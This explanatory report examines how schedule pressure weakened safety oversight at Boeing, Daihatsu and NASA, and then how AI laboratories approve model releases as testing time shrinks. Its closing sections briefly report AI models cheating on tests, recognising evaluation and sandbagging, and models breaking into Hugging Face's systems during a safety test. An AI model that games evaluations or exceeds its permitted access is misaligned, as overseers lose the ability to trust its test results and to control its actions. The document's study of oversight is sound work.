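| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS (2012) | At least four knew, and none told the FAA |
| Boeing decided to play down MCAS as a new function (2013) | One agreed, and no evidence shows that the FAA heard about it |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly or react to false sensor readings (2016) | One raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA |
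| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most aircraft (2017) | One knew and took no action to inform the FAA |

The warning in the last case was a standard feature of the approved design, but a software mistake made it depend on an optional display. As a result, it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing found the mistake in August 2017 and decided, with a designee's consent, to postpone the repair until 2020. It had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA did not consider the warning necessary for safety, but it required every aircraft to match the approved design.

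Not all of these cases involved a broken rule. For example, Boeing had no duty to give the FAA the result of the simulator test. The designees may have stayed silent because they believed they had done their job by raising a problem with colleagues, or that the problem was not serious.

Some of Boeing's designees were also under pressure. In a survey Boeing ran in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, 39% of the designees who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House investigators. The figures could be too low if designees who feared retaliation were less likely to respond, or too high if those with a grievance were more likely to. The international panel separately found signs of undue pressure on the designees.

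The survey covered the designees' work in general, so it can't show that pressure caused the silence in any of the four cases. It does show why legal independence was a weak protection. An FAA engineer who found a problem with MCAS would have had no stake in the Southwest contract, but a designee who reported the same problem could have cost their employer a lot of money.

### Delegation and missing information

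The 2013 and 2016 cases are the clearest failures of delegation. In both, a designee who held the FAA's authority knew something relevant that the agency did not. If an FAA engineer had been doing the designee's job, the FAA would have known about the plan to play down MCAS and the worries about its sensor.

It is less clear whether ending delegation would have alerted the FAA to the simulator test result. An FAA engineer working alongside Boeing's staff might have heard about the ten-second response, but one reviewing Boeing's submissions at the agency would not have, because Boeing had no record of sending the relevant documents. Ending delegation would have helped only if the FAA's engineers had also had access to Boeing's internal work, or if a rule had required Boeing to share it.

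Other failures had little to do with designees. Boeing never redid the failure analysis for the stronger MCAS, so reviewers at Boeing and the FAA had no updated analysis to read. Boeing also had not tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with a combination of failures that triggered MCAS unintentionally, along with all the resulting warnings. It acknowledged both omissions to the FAA in December 2018. A regulator with its own engineers might have asked for this work, but only if the engineers had known that the design had changed.

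The House investigators also found poor communication between the FAA offices responsible for certifying the MAX's new systems. FAA officials, rather than a designee, approved the removal of MCAS from the manual, but they based their decision on an outdated understanding of the software. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), the international panel found that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that the panel thought the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. The FAA therefore needed more capable reviewers as well as better briefings.

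Direct review by the FAA can fail too, as it did with the 787, an earlier Boeing aircraft. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery fires. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire. The FAA had reviewed that assessment and missed the gap. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts on the 787's protection against lightning. Taking work back from designees would not by itself prevent either kind of failure.

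The special advisory committee's finding that the delegation system was sound has some support, because the FAA could not have done all the work itself without many more engineers. *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (Insurance Journal, 2021) reports that the inspector general found the agency still struggling with limited engineering resources in 2021. A shortage of staff is a good reason to delegate, but it also makes delegation harder to supervise, and the same audit found that the FAA had not put thorough oversight of Boeing's designees in place.

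Boeing did act on some problems. After a pilot accidentally shut down an engine during an early test flight in March 2016, Boeing eventually corrected the fuel switch design, though a former employee said some senior officials had been reluctant. In May 2017, just before the first delivery, Boeing suspended MAX flights because a supplier might have sent defective engine parts. It delivered the first aircraft less than a week later. As at NASA, managers found it easier to stop work over a suspect part than over an untested assumption.

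### Between the two crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same failure on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. They recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches they had used to cut its power, so the next crew did not know how the previous one had regained control.

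The maintenance was also poor. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, and the photographs he later supplied to document the repair showed a different aircraft. Lion Air had a weak safety record, though both pilots on the fatal flight had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. These problems help explain why this aircraft crashed first, but they don't excuse a design in which one bad sensor could set off the failure.

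In early November, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with the stabiliser if a sensor gave false readings. Neither notice named the MCAS software. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they had asked about it.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

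Even if 15 crashes are expected over a fleet's lifetime, the short-term risk can be small, because most of the flights lie far in the future. If the fleet averaged 3,600 aircraft over 25 years (about 3,600 were on order in March 2017), 15 crashes would be one for every 72,000 months of service by a single aircraft. With about 250 aircraft flying, the chance of another crash in the 132 days between the two accidents would have been only about 1.5%. The instructions the FAA had given pilots should have reduced the risk further.

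But the MAX's short record was much worse than that. If deliveries had risen steadily since May 2017, the fleet had been in service for only about 2,100 aircraft-months when the first MAX crashed. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 132 days was about 40%. One crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, so the true chance could have been far lower or higher. But if the FAA's estimate was right, the chance of losing an aircraft so early had been only about 3%, so the agency had good reason to suspect its estimate was too low.

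FAA officials repeatedly said that they lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop the flights, although the FAA already knew about one crash and a design fault, and had itself forecast more deaths. Delegation and a lack of information from Boeing therefore don't fully explain the decision not to ground the aircraft. Information also failed to circulate within the agency. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast.

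Boeing meanwhile continued to argue for as little training as possible. On 30 January 2019 Pasztor's deputy in the ODA, the office that was supposed to represent the FAA inside Boeing, wrote to the FAA proposing that pilots learn about MCAS from printed material alone. This was less training than the computer course the FAA had approved in 2016. On 1 March the FAA replied that the new software might require more than printed material, and warned Boeing that it was proceeding at its own risk.

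The FAA's oversight office had begun its own study of MCAS on 9 January. In a draft dated 8 February, the office questioned some assumptions about how pilots would respond, but found that Boeing had complied with the regulations and that no corrective action was necessary. The draft was still with FAA managers when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March. An FAA employee opened and printed the draft the next day. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

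## 2020 to 2026: what was repaired in aviation, cars and spaceflight, and with what result

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, and a month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes extensive changes to delegation, along with a requirement that manufacturers adopt formal safety management systems. Four of the Act's provisions dealt with problems that the MAX investigations had exposed:

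- The FAA must approve every new design designee that a manufacturer selects from 1 January 2022, according to the text of the law on govinfo. A manufacturer can get permission to appoint someone provisionally for up to 30 days, as the copy on CustomsMobile shows.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a designee's work breaks the law and faces a civil penalty for each violation, according to Civic Source's *49 U.S.C. § 44742*.
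- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical system.

The disclosure rule describes MCAS almost exactly. Boeing never redid its failure analysis after redesigning MCAS. The rule alone could not have made Boeing do so, but learning of the redesign would have given the FAA a reason to ask for a new analysis.

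The ban on interference is narrow. It covers "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant as improper influence, and other duties that conflict with a designee's work for the FAA. A manager who gives a difficult designee a smaller pay rise the following year would be hard to catch under either part.

### The expert panel's visit to Boeing

The Act also required an outside review of how Boeing managed its designees. The panel's 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines, universities, a law firm and other manufacturers. They interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Their report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA, February 2024), made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

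Boeing had more than 1,000 designees. In 2021 it moved their management away from its design engineers and business units, and the panel judged that this reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decided who was furloughed first. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A designee's company supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA.

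Some designees told the panel that their managers had treated them differently, or given them new assignments they had not asked for, after concerns about interference came up. These accounts show that retaliation was still possible, but not how common it was. The protections had also made some designees and other engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. That made it harder for experienced designees to train new ones at a time when many were leaving.

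In 2019 Boeing set up Speak Up, an online portal for reporting concerns confidentially. Employees doubted it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A manager could also end up investigating a report from their own chain of command.

The panel put the burden on Boeing to prove its commitment to safety. When the panel asked for figures on whether the changes for designees were working, Boeing supplied none. The panel therefore could not tell how much difference the changes had made, but this does not show that they had failed.

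FAA managers were also part of the problem. FAA staff described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the designees and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. Protecting designees from their employer does not help if the regulator overrules them in the employer's favor. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, seven of which were addressed to the FAA alone.

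### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The plug is a section of fuselage that fills an exit opening the airline doesn't use. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that the four bolts meant to hold the door plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Boeing's analysis showed that one correctly placed bolt would have held it. Without any bolts, the plug moved upward over 154 flights until it came free, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*.

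Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets and closed it the next day. Boeing's procedure required them to create a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection after they put the parts back. Nobody created one, so nobody inspected the plug. No worker with experience of opening or closing such a plug was on duty at either time.

Boeing's staff had been having trouble with this procedure for at least ten years. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the problems had appeared in internal audits, quality alerts and employees' reports through Speak Up, according to California Insider's *Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off*. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections, but the problems persisted. The FAA's audit planning and record systems could not reliably identify repeated violations.

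The accident is weak evidence about most of the 2020 Act, which dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, because the plug's design was sound and the factory had failed to follow it. It is stronger evidence about taking approvals away from the manufacturer. Since November 2019 the FAA itself had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, confirming that the individual aircraft matched the approved design and was safe to fly. Government employees therefore gave the Alaska aircraft its final approval, but they depended on factory records that did not show that anyone had opened the plug.

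The evidence of schedule pressure is thinner for the door plug blowout. The NTSB gave the probable cause as inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) adds that Boeing's voluntary safety management system had not identified the risk in the two years before the accident. These findings do not depend on whether Boeing was under schedule pressure.

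### A limit on production

After the blowout, the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month. The cap addressed schedule pressure more directly than any rule about designees, because it removed most of the reward for hurrying. Boeing also had to show that its factory was under control before it could build faster. In 2025 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told a hearing that the company would not increase production without evidence of a stable system (Fortune, 2025).

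At first the cap had little direct effect on output. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that production fell well below 38 a month in 2024, as Boeing dealt with investigations and a strike that stopped work for almost eight weeks. The FAA raised the cap to 42 a month in October 2025.

A year later Boeing was still struggling to stabilise production at 47 a month. According to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026), Ortberg said this was taking longer than expected and Boeing now planned to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027. He also said rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own figure, and the cap was one of many changes at Boeing in that period.

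The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including those connected with the blowout. The fines would be at most about a quarter of Boeing's profit on one MAX, based on Moody's estimate of that profit. A limit on Boeing's aircraft production threatened far more of its income.

### What Boeing had regained by December 2026

In 2022 the FAA had also taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new 787s. FAA officials tried to return this authority to Boeing for both types in August 2023, but the blowout later ended the plan. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, says the Transportation Department's inspector general later found no objective criteria behind the attempt. It also says that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing at the time and that the case for the 787 rested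 on three inspections.

The second attempt was more careful. In May 2025 the FAA renewed for three years Boeing's general authority to use designees. That September the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that it and Boeing had comparable findings on production quality over eight months, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

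Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two inspectors, because both see aircraft from the same factory. But Boeing knew the FAA was making the comparison, and similar results could mean that both were missing the same faults. The trial was also too short to reliably reveal rare faults. If Boeing built 42 MAX aircraft a month for eight months, or 336 in all, and an average of one in 1,000 had a hidden defect as serious as the missing bolts, there would be about a 71% chance that none of the 336 had such a defect. In that case, even a perfect inspector would have found none.

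Boeing still could not approve a new 737 model by itself, and the FAA continued to inspect and audit its factories. In November 2026 the FAA added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's plant in Everett, Washington. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line there or speed up production, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

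The MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX, was the first airliner to go through certification under the full 2020 Act, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The Act barred the FAA from approving new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. But when it became clear that the MAX 10 would miss that date, Congress exempted it in return for other safety improvements, including better angle-of-attack sensing.

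Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing's MAX 10 After Long Wait* reports that the FAA paused the MAX 10's certification after a software glitch surfaced in late September 2026, although the aircraft was already about six years late and more than 30 customers had ordered it. The agency then decided that the glitch did not need to be fixed before certification, and certified the aircraft on 20 October. Some airlines had reportedly said they would refuse aircraft with that version of the software. The pause shows that the FAA was willing to stop for a software problem when approval was near, but it does not show that the problem came to light because of the Act's disclosure rule.

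### Daihatsu's crash tests

Investigators at Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars owned by Toyota, linked bad safety tests to deadlines much more directly. After a whistleblower came forward, the company admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-impact tests. An independent committee appointed by the company reported on 20 December that it had found 174 more irregularities in 25 types of test. They affected 64 models, some sold under Toyota's name, and three engines. In some crash tests, staff had used a timer to set off an airbag that the car's own sensors should have triggered.

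The oldest case dated from 1989, but cases became more frequent from 2014. The committee blamed extremely tight and rigid development schedules. Daihatsu had developed a successful small car unusually quickly in 2011 and then made short development times standard. Certification tests come near the end of development, so a failure could delay the start of sales, and staff felt they had to pass on the first attempt. Managers left the work to them, and the company had no adequate system for checking the results. The committee held management chiefly responsible.

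This is stronger evidence of a deadline's effect than investigators found at NASA or Boeing, because employees described the pressure that had led them to cheat. However, they had an obvious reason to blame the schedule. The rise after 2014 is suggestive, but it could look larger than it was because records of recent tests are more likely to survive.

The case also fits Vaughan's normalization of deviance poorly. The engineers who accepted foam loss thought they were following the rules, whereas someone who connects an airbag to a timer presumably knows the test is fake. An independent observer at the test might have helped, but better hazard analysis would not have.

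Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and in January 2024 Japan's transport ministry revoked its approval of three. The company promised longer development schedules, among other reforms. A few years without another scandal would be little evidence that the reforms work, since some of the cheating went unnoticed for more than 30 years.

### Starliner comes home empty

In the summer of 2024, NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return to Earth in the capsule that had taken them to the International Space Station. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had launched on 5 June on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner, for a mission of about eight days. As they approached the station, five of the capsule's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working. Four recovered and the crew docked, but helium was also leaking from the propulsion system.

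Boeing said publicly that it was confident Starliner could bring its crew home, but many NASA engineers were not. Although ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, the engineers could not predict with enough confidence how the thrusters would behave on the way down.

Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, chaired the formal review on 24 August. It included the engineering and safety offices that held technical authority, the independent role NASA had created after Columbia. Those offices could appeal a disputed decision to NASA's associate administrator and ultimately to its head, Bill Nelson. Every NASA organisation polled favoured bringing Starliner back without its crew. Nelson announced the decision and said it had been influenced by the loss of two shuttles in a culture where people could not bring information forward.

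NASA had therefore required evidence that the capsule was safe, whereas managers on the night before Challenger's launch had treated uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. The choice was easier in 2024 because Boeing's rival SpaceX could bring the astronauts home in its Dragon capsule if NASA left two seats empty on the next flight to the station. This plan extended the astronauts' stay to more than nine months and embarrassed Boeing.

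Starliner landed safely without its crew on 7 September. This does not show that NASA was too cautious. If the risk of losing the crew had been one in 20, which nobody would have accepted, the capsule would still have landed safely 95% of the time.

NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, is much more critical. The agency reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because the capsule temporarily could not fully control its movement near the station. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, said the agency had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. He also said arguments over how to bring the crew home had deteriorated into unprofessional conduct.

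Starliner's thrusters had also malfunctioned on earlier uncrewed flights. According to Isaacman, investigators often stopped before they found the real cause, or accepted the problem as unexplained. NASA had handled problems with O-rings and foam in much the same way. The August review kept schedule pressure from determining how the astronauts came home, but earlier reviews had let them launch in a capsule whose faults nobody fully understood. The unanimous vote is also poor evidence that people found it easy to object, because the discussions before it had gone so badly.

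### Evidence for four remedies

The table compares what happened after organisations adopted each remedy. None of the cases had a control group, and several remedies took effect at the same time.

| Remedy | Where tried | What followed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reporting line | Boeing's designees, from 2021; NASA's technical authority, in the Starliner decision | Boeing had fewer opportunities to retaliate, but still influenced designees' pay. At NASA, independent offices took part in a decision that went against the schedule. | Moderate that it reduces openings for pressure; weak that it prevents accidents |
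| Protected dissent | The 2020 Act's ban on interference; Boeing's Speak Up portal; NASA's appeal route | Boeing employees distrusted the portal, and reports about the parts-removal procedure did not lead to an effective repair. NASA's objectors prevailed after hostile arguments. | Moderate that a reporting channel alone is not enough; weak that legal protection changes behaviour |
| Disclosure of changes | The 2020 Act, including the MAX 10's certification | The FAA paused over a software glitch, then approved the aircraft without requiring a fix first. | Very weak, since the Act may have had nothing to do with the pause |
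| Production limits | 737 MAX, from January 2024 | Boeing reported 40% less rework in final assembly, and its planned increases in production came later than it had hoped. | Moderate that limits reduce the reward for hurrying; weak that they caused the improvement in quality |

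## 2023 to July 2026: how AI laboratories approve releases as testing time shrinks

The FAA could cap Boeing's production because Boeing could not deliver an aircraft without the agency's approval. AI laboratories approve their own models under safety frameworks they write. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Another 11 companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them in writing their rules.

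Under those rules, companies still decide whether to release a model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules. Under the framework, OpenAI measures a model's risk, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and records its reasons. The record must include foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A similar note in Boeing's failure analysis of MCAS might have warned people not to rely on the analysis after the software changed.

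### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's safety rules for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a danger with no precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

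A release review under these rules has up to six steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it has set in advance. The testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses requests, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", which can involve expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.
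3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent that, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board can reverse it.
6. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons, with redactions where it thinks they are necessary.

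OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release, and OpenAI states that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The chief executive or their designee appoints its members for one year at a time and can make decisions without the group. A NASA project manager who disagrees with a ruling by the technical authority has to appeal. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the group's advice without an appeal, although the board may object later.

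OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice for any reviewer, but following it requires the people who assess safety to consider the drawbacks of delay as well.

By the summer of 2026 it was unclear how OpenAI had organised the staff who did this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team in July, a claim OpenAI disputes. In August OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

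### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

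Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models, so most releases fall between reports. Each new model has a system card, and Anthropic also publishes a risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Since July, the report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so part of it may be out of date when it appears. Anthropic made this change so that staff could be thorough without having to add recent developments at short notice.

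Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so executives may have made their decision a month before the review is finished. Anthropic says it wants reviewers to finish before the board considers the report, and may require this later.

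Anthropic has better protection for dissenters than Boeing had. At least 200 employees see the full report. Staff can anonymously report a breach of the policy to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. However, these are written rules, and Boeing's reporting portal also looked adequate on paper.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before a model is broadly deployed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated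 use.

Google DeepMind says it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". An independent assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, was positive overall about the April 2026 update but called its new governance section "thin". It found that the company still relied on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

All three laboratories therefore put the burden of proof on the builder, at least on paper. Their own executives or internal committees decide whether the builder has met it.

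### From six months to a few days

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through six months of safety testing. Two years later, testers had only days to examine o3, a more capable model. These figures come from people involved in the tests who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

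Similar complaints continued in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting much less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

These reports don't establish a measured trend. They don't show how many testers had the same experience, and people who test models for a living have an interest in longer and better-paid tests. Starting the comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the decline, because a laboratory may need longer to test a new generation of model for the first time than to test later models with the same tests and safeguards. Even so, reuse would have to eliminate nearly all the work to explain a drop from six months to a few days.

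OpenAI had said it would test models for dangerous uses after *fine-tuning*, but the Financial Times also reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of data. Someone trying to build a biological weapon might do this, so a test without fine-tuning can underestimate the danger. Outsiders could check the newspaper's claim against OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, which gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models.

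About four days after that article, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI now says that testers should match their methods to the access users will have. For example, they might fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it. This is coherent, since people who can only send a model questions usually can't retrain it. But most of OpenAI's models might therefore no longer need the test the company had been criticised for omitting. o3 was the first model OpenAI released under the new version, and the company reported its Safety Advisory Group's finding that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of the three areas.

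### A testing deadline that hurried the tests

Anthropic's early history shows that a deadline meant to improve safety can also make testing worse. Its original policy called for a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 it admitted finishing its latest round three days late. In a notice kept on its policy page, the company said the extra days had let staff draw out more of the model's abilities and had improved the results (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had still left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

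Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the three-month rule had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. This is the company's own account, and a longer interval also suits a company that wants to spend less on testing. But Anthropic disclosed the lapse voluntarily, and its explanation is plausible because frequent tests are of little use if each one is too rushed to find problems.

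### What automation can replace

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automated tests had made its reviews more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI made the same argument in its 2025 framework, saying it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

How far that is true depends on why a test takes a long time. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 1,000, and a tester can run 100 sessions a day. The chance that the tester has seen nothing wrong is 61% after five days and 1.5% after six weeks. OpenAI is right in this example, because an automated system that runs 840 sessions a day could complete the tester's six weeks of sessions in five days with no loss of thoroughness.

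The usage limits that testers described to Axios remove that advantage for outsiders. A tester with an excellent automated system can't run 840 sessions if the laboratory's connection allows only 100. Laboratories could fix this fairly easily by providing more computing capacity, without delaying the release.

Automation helps less when people have to design the test or judge its results. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 flaws for a test would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million.

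OpenAI recognises these limits and uses deep dives to check whether the automated tests still measure what they should. But the Safety Advisory Group doesn't have to order a deep dive for every release. If a model stays below the pass marks, the group can conclude that it is not dangerous and recommend no further action, which works only if the pass marks are right.

More testing time would not solve every problem either. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Axios that models were cheating more in tests and learning to recognise when they were being tested. If a model behaves well only when observed, an extra month of testing may add to the misleading evidence. OpenAI calls this risk *sandbagging*, and says its testers should either overcome it or assume that the model is as capable as it plausibly could be.

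Chan argued that test periods were short and access was limited because laboratories let outside evaluators in voluntarily. Evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains about having only four days may not get to test the next model. Boeing's designees faced a similar conflict, though they at least had legal authority to withhold approval.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing company Apollo Research, thinks evaluators should start earlier, while a laboratory is still training the model. He argues that a capable model with the wrong goals could do harm during training or internal tests. A few days before the Axios article, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, even a long review just before release comes too late to address some of the danger.

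### Testing a different version of the model

Laboratories save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, as they train it. If they test an early checkpoint while training continues, they can finish the review sooner, but the model they release differs slightly from the one they tested.

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the safety tests in its system card had been run on a different version of the model from the one that went on sale. An OpenAI engineer said publicly that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to establish that a model was not dangerous, not to measure exactly how capable it was. This is only one employee's explanation, but it directly attributes the practice to the pace of releases.

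A former technical employee told the Financial Times in 2025 that testing checkpoints instead of the final models was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical.

The engineer's argument works for a model far below a danger threshold. If a checkpoint scores 20% on a test with a pass mark of 60%, a few more weeks of training might add a few points but probably won't change the result. At 57%, the same few points would change it. A laboratory that tests checkpoints therefore needs to know how much its models usually improve between the test and the release, and could publish that figure for past models.

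Some differences between the tested and released versions are deliberate. OpenAI's testers often need a version, never given to customers, that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Testing it should make the released model look more dangerous than it is. Testing an early checkpoint is more likely to make the released model look less dangerous than it is, because the final model has had more training.

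OpenAI's belief in automated testing also weakens its case for relying on checkpoints. If the tests are automatic and take only days, the company could rerun them on the finished model and compare the scores with the checkpoint's to see whether the two were "nearly identical".

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests for every new frontier model the company plans to release to the public. It requires them for smaller updates if the update brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. Someone therefore has to notice the increase before the framework requires the tests that would measure it.

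### When low scores no longer prove safety

Until about 2025, laboratories could defend most releases by showing that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. For example, a model that failed a biology test was unlikely to be able to help anyone build a biological weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this argument was weakening. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on Lab-Bench's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

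A high score on such a test removes the easiest proof that a model is safe, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The laboratory then has to show that its safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm. Chan, who was still at METR, told Transformer that laboratories were "not at all" ready to do this, because tests of safeguards were rudimentary and nobody had standardised them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, predicted that arguments that a model is safe because it's incapable of causing harm would fail within a year.

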